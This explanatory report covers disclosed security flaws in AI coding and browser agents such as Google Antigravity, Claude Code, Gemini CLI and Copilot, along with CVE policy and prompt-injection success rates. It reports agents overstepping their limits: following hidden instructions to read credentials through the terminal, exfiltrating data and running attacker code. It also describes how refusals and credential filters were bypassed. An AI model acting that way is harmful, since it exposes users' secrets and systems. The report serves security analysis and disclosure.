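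A reader on the discussion site Hacker News asked why Google hadn't denied the agent access to sensitive files. The programmer Simon Willison replied that an agent is much more useful if it can run the code it writes to see whether it works. But once an agent can run arbitrary code, that code can read any file the user can, so restricting only the agent's file-reading tool leaves a large gap. Google could close the gap by running the agent's code in an isolated environment, but that takes more engineering and limits what the agent can do.

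The code execution entry described an issue with the same cause but a different effect. The issue applied only when the policy for terminal commands was set to "Auto", the default, or "Turbo", which runs nearly every command without asking. Under "Off", the third setting, Antigravity was supposed to automatically run only commands the user had approved in advance. Google asked researchers to report any attack that worked under "Off".

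A careful reader could act on this by turning automatic execution off and approving commands by hand. The data exfiltration entry offered no equivalent step. Willison (2025), in *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*, instead advised programmers to limit the damage by letting agents see only credentials for accounts that are separate from their live systems and have strict spending limits.

Rehberger and Willison both reported that Google told readers its team was working on fixes. Willison added that, according to Google, known issues did not qualify for bounty rewards. Neither mentioned a target date for the fixes.

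Willison also wrote that the listed attacks went "through the browser agent", but the text Mindgard reproduced excludes the browser agent from both entries. Mindgard's version is more reliable here because Mindgard quoted the scope lines directly.

### The public accounts of 25 November

Swanda, Mindgard and Rehberger all published on 25 November, and Willison linked the same day to an account by PromptArmor, which monitors the security of AI suppliers. In PromptArmor's test, a user gave the agent a web page posing as a guide to integrating business software. Hidden text on the page led the agent to collect credentials and code and send them out through the browser.

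Two safeguards failed during the test. Antigravity's file reader blocked access to the credentials file, but the agent read it through the terminal. The browser's default list of approved sites included a public service that lets anyone record incoming requests, and removing that service from the list would have been easy.

PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* explains that the company did not report the flaw privately first, because Google had indicated that it already knew about data exfiltration risks. As a result of its general warning, Google got no advance notice of two specific mistakes, at least one of which was simple to fix. It isn't clear that the known-issues page covered this attack, because the attacker's text misled the main agent, which was in scope, but the data left through the browser agent, which was not. PromptArmor said it had found three other leaks that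 didn't need the browser.

PromptArmor thought warning users was a poor substitute for fixing the problem. Antigravity encourages users to run several agents at once in the background, and its recommended settings let the model decide when to involve a person. PromptArmor considered it "extremely implausible" that users would check every action or keep sensitive data away from the agent.

Rehberger described five weaknesses:

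- The agent could download and run an attacker's program under the default settings.
- It followed instructions written in characters that people can't see on the screen.
- It used outside tools without asking for approval, once the user had connected them through the Model Context Protocol (a standard way to link a model to other services).
- It could leak data through a tool for fetching web pages.
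- It could leak data by displaying images.

He withheld the attack instructions and told users which settings to change, but also suggested using a different editor until Google fixed the problems. He withheld some other flaws until Google fixed them, declined to fix them or missed his disclosure deadlines.

Rehberger tested the first weakness with two models available in Antigravity, Google's Gemini 3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Many models refuse commands that look malicious, but he got past the refusals of both. He regards a model's refusal as a suggestion, not a security boundary. Google admitted much the same about enforcement, in milder terms.

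A researcher known as p1njc70r had publicly disclosed the image-based leak the week before. According to p1njc70r's post, which Willison quoted, Google knew about the leak and classed the report as intended behaviour. Rehberger had reproduced the same leak from an example he had used against another product, Windsurf.

### The flaws that came from Windsurf

Windsurf is an AI code editor, and Google had paid about $2.4 billion for a non-exclusive licence to its code. Rehberger had reported vulnerabilities to Windsurf in May 2025, before the deal, and had written about them publicly in August. When Google released Antigravity, he checked whether Google had fixed them and found that several still worked, including both data leaks on his list.

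Magid and Kupchik (2026) later found more evidence of the shared code. In *The Space Race*, they noted that names inside Antigravity's software referred to Cascade, Windsurf's coding agent.

Some of these weaknesses were therefore about six months old when Google shipped them. Rehberger doesn't say whether Windsurf passed on his reports, so Google's engineers may not have known about them. But the engineers could have read his August posts, and a company that licenses code for billions of dollars would normally look for published flaws in it.

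Rehberger's "personal guess" is that Google shipped the flaws anyway because the launch caught its security team a bit off guard. This is plausible, since the people who wrote the terms of use may have known about the risks while the security team was still catching up. But Google may also have decided to launch with known weaknesses and fix them afterwards, and the public evidence doesn't show which happened.

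### A change to the page

Also on 25 November, Mindgard noticed that Google had broadened the entry on data exfiltration. It had previously mentioned only Markdown, but now covered "multiple vectors like Markdown, tool invocation, etc." and leaks "by other means". Google had not told Mindgard about the change, even though Mindgard's report was open and Google had cited the page when closing the report four days earlier.

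Mindgard argued that even the new wording did not cover its flaw, because the agent was following a rules file it was designed to obey and the result was a lasting change to the user's computer rather than a leak. Google could answer that a rules file in a stranger's project is also untrusted material. Mindgard has a better argument under the code execution entry, because its attack worked with the command policy set to "Off", the case Google had asked researchers to report.

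Google may simply have been adding newly reported routes, since the words about tools fit the leak through a web-fetching tool that Rehberger described. The edit probably wasn't aimed at Mindgard's flaw, which the new text still didn't describe. But researchers need to know what a list contained on the day they submitted a report, particularly if Google uses it to refuse a reward. A dated record of changes would have addressed most of Mindgard's complaint.

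Later that day Google told Mindgard that it had passed the flaw to the product team, which would decide whether to fix it. Google initially thought the flaw was not severe enough for a reward, but said a panel would look at it again. This reply was much more useful than the one on 21 November, but Google sent it only after Mindgard had published.

### Why Google posted the list

Google said little about why it listed Antigravity's weaknesses before fixing them. Its reported statements describe a policy of openness but don't explain that decision. In a statement quoted by The Mainstream's *Google’s Antigravity AI coding platform faces security concerns after launch* (2025), Google encouraged outside researchers to report vulnerabilities "so we can identify and address them quickly". It also promised to post updates publicly while it rolled out fixes, according to Analytics Insight's *Google’s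 Antigravity Faces Security Warnings Within 24 Hours of Launch*. A summary of InfoWorld's *Security researchers caution app developers about risks in using Google Antigravity* also mentions a plan to post known problems.

Others gave less flattering reasons. PromptArmor wrote that many AI companies were using disclaimers instead of mitigating the core issues. Mindgard complained about companies that dismiss real vulnerabilities or quietly reframe them.

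Google's use of the page suggests a more ordinary motive, to save time on duplicate reports. It filed the page under invalid reports and sent the link to Swanda and Mindgard when it rejected their reports. It also told Mindgard that only the first report of a flaw could earn a reward. If Google already knew about both weaknesses at launch, no outsider could have been first.

Google may also have wanted to inform users, but a website for bug hunters is an odd place to do that. Ordinary programmers were much more likely to see the less specific warning inside Antigravity. Knowing why Google published the details would not settle whether doing so helped users more than attackers.

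### What Google has fixed since

The clearest fixes on record are for flaws not on the list. Magid and Kupchik, of the security company Lumia, found that Antigravity on Macs exposed a page to other devices on the same network. The page contained the user's authentication token, which identifies the user to Google's servers. Anyone who obtained the token could use the model in the user's name. Google paid a bounty and fixed the flaw, but no one assigned it a CVE identifier, so a company that follows only CVE records would not have heard about it.

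Google dismissed another of their reports, which described how a malicious program already running on the computer could steal the token from memory. Google's policy excludes such local attacks. Magid and Kupchik objected that an attacker with the token could make Antigravity's own software delete or encrypt files, and that security tools would then attribute the damage to Antigravity rather than the malicious program.

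Another company, Pillar Security, reported a flaw to Google in early January 2026 and made it public in April. An attacker could combine prompt injection with a file-search tool that passed its input to another program without proper checks, and so run programs on the user's computer even in secure mode, Antigravity's strictest setting. CyberScoop explained in April that secure mode is supposed to run commands in an isolated environment, limit network access and stop the agent from writing code outside the working folder. The search tool ran before those limits applied, so they did not stop the attack.

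Google confirmed the flaw Pillar reported, paid a bounty and released a patch on 28 February, according to Particle.news' *Google Patches Antigravity Flaw That Let Prompt Injection Break the Sandbox*. The process took about eight weeks, and Pillar waited at least another month before publishing. This roughly followed the usual order of coordinated disclosure, and it shows that Google did not reject every report involving prompt injection. Pillar could point to a faulty check in ordinary code and a security setting that did not work as Google had promised.

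| Weakness | Google knew by | Fix on record | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration, as listed | 20 November 2025 | None | None for new reports |
| Code execution, as listed | 20 November 2025 | None | None for new reports |
| Persistent command, reported by Mindgard | 19 November 2025 | None | Unlikely, on Google's initial view |
| Exposed token on Macs, reported by Magid and Kupchik | January 2026 | January 2026 | Paid |
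| Secure mode bypass, reported by Pillar | Early January 2026 | 28 February 2026 | Paid |

The empty entries in the table don't prove that the flaws remain, because Google can change the model, the default settings or the program without announcing which weakness it has addressed. Secure mode partly remedies both listed issues for people who turn it on. The strictest settings Mindgard tested in November did not include it, so Google may have added it after the launch. Mindgard's *Google Antigravity IDE Persistent Code Execution* (2025), a short entry on the flaw Mindgard found, has dates for discovery, reporting and publication but none for a fix.

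Rehberger had called the repairs relatively simple. He was mostly asking for controls outside the model, such as human approval before an agent uses a dangerous tool. Google could add those without solving prompt injection, although users would be interrupted more often. Stopping prompt injection itself seems harder, and David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre doubts there will ever be a full remedy.

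*XSS in Firebase Studio (Awarded $7500, Deprecated)* (ndevtk, 2026), published on 19 March 2026, described another way to bypass secure mode and quoted the known-issues page's request to report attacks that worked with automatic execution off. The agent could change a project's settings so that a program ran when the user restarted the editor. Microsoft's agent for Visual Studio Code, the editor Google built Antigravity on, asks the user before making such a change. The write-up listed rewards for three other Google flaws but none for this one.

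This resembles Mindgard's finding from four months earlier, because both attacks had the agent write to a settings file that the editor would later act on. Turning off automatic commands doesn't help much if the agent can still edit a file that makes the editor run a command. The two attacks changed different files, so the resemblance doesn't show that Mindgard's original attack still worked in March.

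A user on Google's developer forum complained, in *Antigravity agent exposed local secrets and performed unrequested external API calls*, that an agent had read and displayed secret values and contacted outside services without being asked. This is weaker evidence because it is one person's unverified account and doesn't mention an attacker. It is unclear whether Google has changed or removed the known-issues page since March.

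## When does an AI agent's behaviour count as a vulnerability?

Most AI developers have not written down how their security rules apply to agents, so a finder and a developer can agree on every detail of an attack and still disagree about whether it exposes a vulnerability. Whether the developer calls the flaw a vulnerability often determines whether the finder gets paid and whether users ever hear about it.

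### Five answers a finder may get

A developer usually answers a report in one of five ways, or combines several of them.

| Answer | Payment | Repair | CVE | Public notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Usual, if the report is in scope and the first | Expected | Recommended once the flaw is public or soon will be | Usually an advisory when the fix is out |
| Known issue | Usually none | Possible, often with no date | Possible | Sometimes a public list, sometimes only a private record |
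| Expected behaviour | Usually none | Unlikely | Unlikely from the developer | At most a warning in the documentation |
| Out of scope | None from that programme | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Will not be fixed | Possible | None planned | Possible | Useful to users, but often missing |

The answers can be combined because they are about different things. "Vulnerability" and "expected behaviour" are judgements about the product. "Known issue" means the developer had already heard about the problem, "out of scope" means the programme does not accept it, and "will not be fixed" describes the engineers' plans. A developer can therefore refuse to pay for a real vulnerability. It can also pay for something it does not consider a vulnerability, as OpenAI does in its safety bounty, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*.

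Whether a flaw can have a CVE should depend only on whether it is judged to be a vulnerability in the product. Under the CVE Program's rules, the organisations that assign identifiers should do so whether or not a fix exists. A developer that belongs to the programme normally gets the first chance to assign one for its own product. If the flaw is already public and the developer refuses, or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising organisation must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If it decides that one does, it must have someone else assign the identifier. So, at least under the rules, a developer can't prevent a flaw from getting a CVE just by calling it expected behaviour.

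### A test in four questions

Researchers disagree about whether flaws in AI systems need special treatment. Piao and colleagues describe one view that attacks on models are different because they exploit rules the model has inferred from data, which older ways of thinking about threats did not cover. On the other view they describe, only the outcome matters, so a command that leaks private data is a vulnerability whether the attacker wrote it as a database query or an English sentence.

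The outcome view is easier to apply, but it needs some way to tell a security failure from a merely unwelcome output. Four questions are useful here:

- Who supplied the input?
- Whose authority did the agent use?
- Which boundary did the result cross?
- What protection had the developer promised?

A user who gets a chatbot to write something rude has found a jailbreak, not a vulnerability. He supplied the input, used only his own access and received the output himself, so nothing crossed a boundary between one person and another. The developer did train the model to refuse, but that was a rule about content. This classification agrees with the CVE Program's advice that behaviour without a security impact should not count. If the same trick made a shop's chatbot reveal another customer's address, that would count as a vulnerability, because the chatbot would be using the shop's authority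 to expose someone else's data.

A hidden instruction that makes an agent send a private file is a much clearer case of a vulnerability. A stranger wrote the instruction, the agent used the user's access to the file, and the file went to someone with no right to it. A warning from the developer doesn't settle the matter, because any company could then avoid having a flaw counted as a vulnerability by warning users about it. The CVE Program's rules allow an assigning organisation to excuse default settings that are consistently well documented and widely known, but they recommend treating surprising or poorly documented defaults as vulnerabilities. Few users would expect a web page's author to receive their files.

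The hardest of these cases is harmful code in a folder the user has marked as trusted, because a stranger wrote the code but the user chose to trust the folder. If the developer explained in the product that trusting a folder may let programs run, it can fairly call it expected behaviour when one does. The CVE Program takes a similar view of well-documented changes that an authorised user makes to the default settings.

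Whether the behaviour counts as a vulnerability depends largely on what the user agreed to, though. Someone who trusts a folder has not clearly agreed to let it change how the editor behaves in every other project, which is what Mindgard's attack on Antigravity did. The user's click is also weaker evidence of consent when the agent won't load without it, as Mindgard found, so a developer that relies on consent needs to offer a usable way to refuse.

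### Three agents that leaked credentials on GitHub

The security researcher Aonan Guan found a case in which three companies gave different answers to much the same attack. GitHub Actions runs automated jobs when something happens in a software project, such as an outsider filing a bug report or proposing a change to the code. Many projects now use AI agents for some of these jobs. *Comment and Control* (Guan, 2026), published on 15 April, showed that text in a bug report or proposed change could make three such agents reveal the project's credentials. Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University helped Guan test the method on the second and third agents.

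| Agent | Credentials exposed | Reward | Developer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review (Anthropic) | Anthropic API key and GitHub access token | $100 | Blocked one command and updated the documentation |
| Gemini CLI Action (Google) | Gemini API key | $1,337 | Added protective instructions to the model |
| Copilot Agent (GitHub) | Four credentials, including GitHub tokens | $500 | Said it was exploring further restrictions |

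An API key lets whoever holds it use the model at the owner's expense. A GitHub token can let its holder read or change the project, depending on its permissions. The first two agents could start work as soon as the outsider posted the text, so nobody on the project had to make a mistake. With Copilot, someone on the project had to assign the bug report to the agent, but the malicious part was invisible to people reading the page. GitHub had also added three defences around Copilot to stop credentials from leaking, and Guan got past all of them.

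Not every project that used these agents was exposed. By default, GitHub withholds a project's secrets from jobs triggered by an outsider's proposed change, although some projects override this. Guan does not estimate how many projects were at risk.

Anthropic received the report in October 2025 and asked whether the attack could also steal GitHub tokens. It could, and in November Anthropic raised the flaw's severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10 and paid Guan $100, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*. That is a strange amount for a flaw Anthropic itself rated critical. Under the policy it posted in May 2026, Anthropic may pay $100 when a report leads only to a change in documentation. It may already have been reasoning in a similar way, although in this case it changed the code too.

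On the first three questions of the test, all the attacks look like vulnerabilities. An outsider supplied the text, the agent acted with the maintainers' credentials, and the outsider could then read those credentials. The companies that resisted the label mostly argued about what they had promised. Anthropic replied that its agent "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection," but the agent's job is to review proposed changes, which often come from strangers. Telling customers about this limit before they install the agent is useful, but a warning added after Guan's report came too late for the people already using it.

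GitHub at first closed the report, saying that this was a known issue without significant security risk and that its staff could not reproduce it. Guan replied by showing them the part of Copilot's code that filtered credentials out of the commands the agent ran. GitHub reopened the report and paid him, but called the problem a "previously identified architectural limitation." Guan's reply is a good model for other finders because a filter is evidence of what a company intends to prevent, even if the company never promised in writing to prevent it.

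The repairs were modest. Guan told SecurityWeek (*Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*) that Google's new instructions left the Gemini agent with the same tools. He thought Anthropic's agent still had more tools than a security reviewer needs. He also thought an attacker could get around the blocked command, but he had not attempted a full bypass after the fix.

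None of the three companies had assigned a CVE or published a security advisory by the time Guan went public. He told Lyons (2026), in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*, that he knew some users were "pinned to a vulnerable version." A project pins a version when it sets its automated jobs to keep using one release. This protects the project from unexpected changes, but it also keeps out later fixes until someone updates the pinned version. The Next Web points out that vulnerability scanners would not flag the old version without a CVE, and that security teams had no advisory to track.

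The CVE Program's rules recommend disclosing a flaw and assigning it a CVE identifier if it could cause significant harm or requires people other than the developer to act. Guan's finding about Anthropic's agent seems to meet both conditions, since Anthropic had rated it critical and users of pinned versions had to update. But because this is only a recommendation, Anthropic did not clearly break the rules by staying silent.

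### The dispute over the Model Context Protocol

The argument over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for linking models to other services, concerns a design that many companies share. In MCP's local form, an application uses a command in its configuration to start a helper program on the same computer, then exchanges messages with it. OX Security, which sells software security tools, objects in *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* that Anthropic's code passes whatever is in the configuration straight to the computer as a command. The command runs even if it doesn't start a working helper.

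This is harmless when the user writes the configuration, because the user can already run commands. It becomes dangerous when a product lets someone else change the configuration, perhaps through an unprotected web page or an agent that follows instructions in hidden text.

OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* estimates that up to 200,000 installations are vulnerable. According to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, OX had confirmed 7,374 on the public internet, less than 4 per cent of the estimate. The 150 million downloads in OX's title are an even weaker measure of how many people are at risk, since automated systems download the same package repeatedly. OX's direct tests are better evidence. Its researchers ran commands on six live commercial platforms, and nine of the eleven MCP marketplaces they tried accepted a malicious test program.

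OX contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026 and asked it to change the design. Its proposals included making MCP allow only approved commands by default and requiring developers to opt in explicitly to anything more dangerous. Anthropic declined, but later advised developers in its security documentation to use the local connection "with caution". It did not object to OX publishing.

Published accounts of Anthropic's reasons conflict. flyingpenguin quotes the company as believing that the design "does represent a secure default", while The Register's *AI vendors' response to security flaws* (2026) prints nearly the same sentence with a "not" in it. The version without "not" fits Anthropic's refusal to change anything, so The Register probably made a mistake. Both versions describe what Anthropic told OX. According to VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*, the only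 word Anthropic put on the record was "expected".

Other maintainers gave OX similar replies. LangChain, which makes a toolkit for building AI applications, said each application's author must check input from untrusted sources. The maintainers of FastMCP, a library for building MCP programs, said the behaviour was not a vulnerability because the specification calls for it. Google called the flaw in Gemini CLI a known issue, with no CVE and no fix planned in the near term. Cursor said its users must accept a change to the configuration before it takes effect.

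Cursor's reply points to a real difference between products. OX found the same design in five coding tools but says that only Windsurf, whose flaw has a CVE, could be attacked without the user doing anything. OX's summary on the same page contradicts this by also listing Cursor under attacks that need no click. A confirmation prompt isn't much protection if users accept it out of habit, but it does give them a chance to stop the attack.

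OX argues that leaving the checks to application authors has already failed. Flowise, a tool for building AI applications, restricted which commands its users could enter, and OX got past the restrictions in one step. One weak filter doesn't prove that every filter will be weak, though flyingpenguin treats this one as proof that filtering cannot work under MCP's design. GitHub's own installation withstood OX's tests, according to SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks*.

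GitHub's success also matters for the CVEs, because the CVE Program's rules depend on whether a shared specification can be used securely. If it can, each product that uses it insecurely gets its own identifier, and a single identifier covers the whole problem only if no secure use exists. OX's research led to about ten CVEs for individual products, which fits Anthropic's position better than OX's. OX's table of these flaws marked only three of the ten entries as patched, so the products received identifiers without waiting for fixes.

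None of this makes Anthropic's default a good one. The thirty or so reports OX sent suggest that many application authors either did not know about the danger or did not handle it well. An explicit opt-in for arbitrary commands would protect the customers of developers who never read the security documentation, at some inconvenience to developers who have good reason to run such commands. Anthropic's critics would have a stronger case if they argued for the safer default as a better design, rather than calling the current one a vulnerability.

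### Whether a design risk should have an identifier

Developers who prefer the term "design risk" to "vulnerability" have reasonable arguments. A CVE record is most useful when it identifies a safe version, and no version of a current language model is completely safe from prompt injection. People would soon learn to ignore a scanner that flagged every installation indefinitely. The CVE Program accepts part of this argument, and in its rules it advises against treating each bypass of an inherently imperfect detection method as a vulnerability. New wording that gets past Google's protective instructions would therefore not normally deserve its own identifier.

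Users also accept some of the risk when they turn off the approval prompts and connect an agent to a live database. Lastly, a CVE is meant to identify a particular weakness in a particular product. Language models in general sometimes follow instructions in the text they read, so a CVE record for that behaviour would not help anyone decide what to do.

The case against withholding an identifier is that users meanwhile cannot look up the flaw, patch it or even discuss it with their suppliers. The Next Web argues that a stolen token does the same damage whether the thief used prompt injection or a conventional flaw in the code, and this seems right. The CVE Program's rules also favour assignment more than the developers' replies suggest. An assigning organisation may not refuse an identifier solely because the product uses AI. If it has made a reasonable effort and still can't decide, it should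 assign one so that people can at least discuss the problem.

The arguments for calling such behaviour a "design risk" are sound for a model's general susceptibility to prompt injection, but weak for what a company has built around the model. Anthropic's review agent read text from strangers while it had access to secrets and a tool for running commands. Engineers can change that combination in a specific release without first solving prompt injection, so a vulnerability identifier could describe it just as it would describe a missing access check.

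Treating an agent's behaviour as a vulnerability would not necessarily produce thousands of CVEs, because the CVE rules count flaws separately only if they can be fixed independently of one another. If a hundred different hidden messages all exploit the same unnecessary permission, removing that permission stops all of them, so they count as one vulnerability.

### Agent flaws that have received CVEs

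In 2025 Microsoft assigned the identifier CVE-2025-32711 to a prompt injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into its office software. The flaw, which its finders called EchoLeak, had a severity of 9.3 and let an attacker extract private data without the user clicking on anything. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, dates the flaw's publication to 11 June 2025 and describes it as "Ai command injection". By then Microsoft had fixed the flaw on its own servers. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reports that customers had nothing to install and that there was no evidence of malicious use.

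GCVE's copy of the record, *CVE-2025-32711*, shows that Microsoft assigned the identifier itself, marked the product as a hosted-only service, and filed the flaw under an existing category for injection attacks. The flaw received a CVE even though it was in a cloud product and involved a language model, and no new category of weakness was needed. Microsoft has continued this practice, as in its May 2026 advisory *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*.

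EchoLeak received an identifier even though it had already been fixed and Microsoft's customers could do nothing about it. Guan's findings received none, although some users of pinned agents on GitHub, which Microsoft owns, needed to act. The record of EchoLeak is still useful because a company can use it to decide whether to check its logs for earlier leaks, but the users of pinned agents had a greater need for one.

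Anthropic has since assigned a CVE in similar circumstances. In August 2026, researchers at the Black Hat security conference presented attacks on coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that needed only one malicious bug report on GitHub. Anthropic released several patches for Claude Code and assigned CVE-2026-54316, according to eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026*. The attack began with prompt injection, but it could run code as well as steal credentials, which may have made it easier to recognise as a conventional vulnerability.

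Under its published rules, OpenAI generally assigns CVE identifiers to flaws in software it distributes, including flaws that users must act to resolve, but generally not to flaws on its servers (OpenAI, 2025). The flaw must be exploitable and important. Misconfigurations do not qualify, and neither do jailbreaks, hallucinations or other model safety issues. OpenAI may reserve an identifier early, but it keeps the record private until disclosure and asks finders not to publish while it works on a fix.

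This policy handles two of the test cases sensibly. The rude jailbreak gets no CVE, and the case of a user who knowingly trusted a harmful folder probably doesn't either. The stolen file is harder to classify. The flaw could qualify if the agent runs as a program on the user's computer, but generally would not if OpenAI runs the same agent on its servers, even though the user loses the same file. OpenAI could also treat following the hidden text as model behaviour, since the policy does not mention prompt injection.

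OpenAI's distinction between distributed software and servers is bad for users when an agent has handled their private data, because they may need to check for earlier leaks, as with EchoLeak. It may also conflict with the CVE Program's rule that an organisation may not decide whether to assign a CVE identifier on the basis of cloud technology alone, although the word "generally" in OpenAI's policy leaves it room to comply.

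OpenAI or someone else has occasionally assigned a CVE identifier to a flaw in an OpenAI product. CVELogic's *openai CVE Vulnerabilities & CVE List* contains two entries, one of them for Operator, an agent that uses a web browser and runs on OpenAI's servers. The flaw let an attacker imitate the browser's on-screen controls and capture what the user typed. The attack deceived the person watching the agent and did not depend on the agent following hidden instructions.

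A short list like this is weak evidence that OpenAI's products have few flaws, because the policy covers only vulnerabilities found outside OpenAI's standard internal security processes. If OpenAI's engineers find and fix a serious flaw in a program on users' computers, the policy does not commit the company to assigning it a CVE.

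## How do other developers publish weaknesses they have not fixed?

Google named two weaknesses in Antigravity and said it was working on fixes. Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly published more general material, such as warnings, test results and admissions that prompt injection has no complete solution. Anthropic's test results are the most detailed and show a large improvement since 2025. Its warnings have been less useful. In January 2026 it launched an agent, Claude Cowork, with a data exfiltration flaw that a researcher had reported in another Claude product eleven weeks earlier. It told users about the risk only in general terms.

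### Warnings and documentation

A warning at first use, like the one about data exfiltration on Antigravity's opening screen, is shown to everyone who opens the product. But it has room for only a sentence or two, and many people will click past it to start work.

Documentation can give more detail. On its safety page for Cowork, Anthropic says that Claude can check each action before carrying it out. If the user has set a tool from an outside service to "Always allow", however, Claude skips the check unless the service has marked the tool as destructive. Users who read this can change the setting for any tool that could send data out. But few people read such pages before they start using a product, and some warnings are published late. Anthropic published its warning about its code review agent only after Guan's report.

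### Success rates for Anthropic's browser agent

Anthropic's agent for the Chrome browser reads pages, clicks links and fills in forms using the user's existing logins. When Anthropic began a pilot in August 2025, it also published how often attacks on the agent succeeded. In 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios, 23.6 per cent of attacks succeeded without defences and 11.2 per cent succeeded with them, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Launches Claude-for-Chrome Pilot, Warns of Security Risks*. On a separate set of attacks specific to browsers, such as instructions hidden in form fields, the defences cut the success rate from 35.7 per cent to zero.

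Anthropic said it still had vulnerabilities to fix before a general release. Willison (2025) could call the 11.2 per cent of attacks that succeeded "a catastrophic failure rate" only because Anthropic had published the number. His criticism seems fair for a product that would let about one attack in nine through.

Anthropic has since repeated the exercise with newer models and harder tests.

| Test | Model | Without extra safeguards | With safeguards |
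|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025: 123 cases | Pilot version | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025: adaptive attacker, 100 attempts per environment | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| 2026: stronger attacks from professional testers | Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7% |
| 2026: the same stronger attacks | Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0% |

The 2026 figures come from Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, which announced the agent's release to all paying customers. Anthropic had retired its first test because none of the attacks in it worked on its newest models.

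The two results for Opus 4.5 show that a low rate of successful attacks on one test may not hold on a harder one. In November 2025, 1.4 per cent of attacks got past the model and Anthropic's new safeguards. On the later test, 16.7 per cent got past the same model with the strongest safeguards from November, about twelve times the earlier rate. Anthropic had also changed the model's settings and the grading method, so the comparison is not exact, but the harder attacks probably explain most of the difference.

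With the current safeguards, 0.3 per cent of attacks still worked on another model, Fable 5. Anthropic said these were all "in low-severity scenarios" and that it was working on them. Much like Google with Antigravity, Anthropic acknowledged unfixed weaknesses and promised to work on them, but Anthropic didn't describe any of them.

### What a success rate measures

A success rate is the number of attacks that worked divided by the number tried, so it depends on what the tester counts as an attempt. Anthropic counts only attacks that the model encountered, so if the agent never opens the page with the hidden instruction, the attack doesn't count as a success for the defences.

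Results also depend on the kind of task. VentureBeat reported from Anthropic's February 2026 system card (the company's report on its tests of a new model) that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. By the 200th attempt, the figure was 78.6 per cent without safeguards and still 57.1 per cent with them. A company could mislead its customers by quoting only the coding result, even though that result is accurate.

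Attackers can also try more than once. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in a test by the security firm Gray Swan, a single very strong attack got through Opus 4.5's safeguards 4.7 per cent of the time. At least one attack got through 33.6 per cent of the time in ten attempts, and 63 per cent of the time in a hundred. If the attempts were independent, those rates would be about 38 per cent and 99 per cent, using the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

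The real figures are lower, probably because some situations are much easier to attack than others. Repeated attempts keep succeeding in the easy situations and failing in the rest. That is good news for the average user, but someone who regularly uses the agent in an easily attacked situation faces a much higher risk than average.

A fixed test uses the same list of attacks on every model, while an adaptive attacker changes the attack after seeing what failed. Fixed tests make it easy to compare models, but they become easier over time because developers train against known attacks. Anthropic adds successful attacks to the library it uses for training, so a falling attack success rate on an old test may partly show that the model has learned that test. The adaptive attacker Anthropic used in November 2025 was closer to a determined criminal, although it combined techniques Anthropic already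 knew were effective. Anthropic found that human researchers were consistently better than automated systems at inventing new attacks.

These differences explain why one company can publish very different numbers for the same model. Anthropic says in its help pages that attacks on Opus 4.8 in Chrome succeeded less than 0.08 per cent of the time in its internal tests. In a Gray Swan test not limited to browsers, attackers with up to 15 attempts succeeded against the same model 5.5 per cent of the time.

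Opus 5 did better on that test. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes Anthropic's figures for attack success, which were 0.2 per cent for one attempt and 2.0 per cent within fifteen. Within fifteen attempts, the rate was 16.5 per cent for Muse Spark, the best model from another company, and 20.0 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic published this comparison itself, so an independent repeat would be useful.

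Attackers failed against Opus 5 in all 129 scenarios in browser tests. The Decoder's resulting headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, goes further than this evidence. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of the attacks people will try, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. They are not a random sample, because attackers look for whatever the tests missed. In Anthropic's own harder test, 3.8 per cent of attacks worked on Opus 5 without extra safeguards, which is another reason for doubt.

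A user's chance of losing data also depends on how many attacks their agent encounters, so these rates alone don't measure it. If a million users' agents each encountered one attack, a rate of 0.3 per cent would mean 3,000 hijacked agents.

### OpenAI's statement about Atlas

OpenAI launched Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent, in October 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's security chief, described several protections at the time, including a "logged out mode", in which the agent works without the user's account credentials, and "Watch Mode", which helps users monitor the agent on sensitive sites.

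Two months later, OpenAI wrote in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It compared the problem to online scams, which people also keep adapting. Nolan (2025) reported the statement the next day in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, along with experts' view that the risks were "a feature not a bug".

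OpenAI also explained that it looks for attacks using a language model it trained to write hidden instructions, rewarding the model when they worked. The attacking model proposes an instruction, and a simulator runs the Atlas agent against it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The model uses that record to improve the instruction, and repeats this several times before settling on a final version. Outsiders cannot see the agent's full reasoning, so OpenAI hopes to find new attacks before they do.

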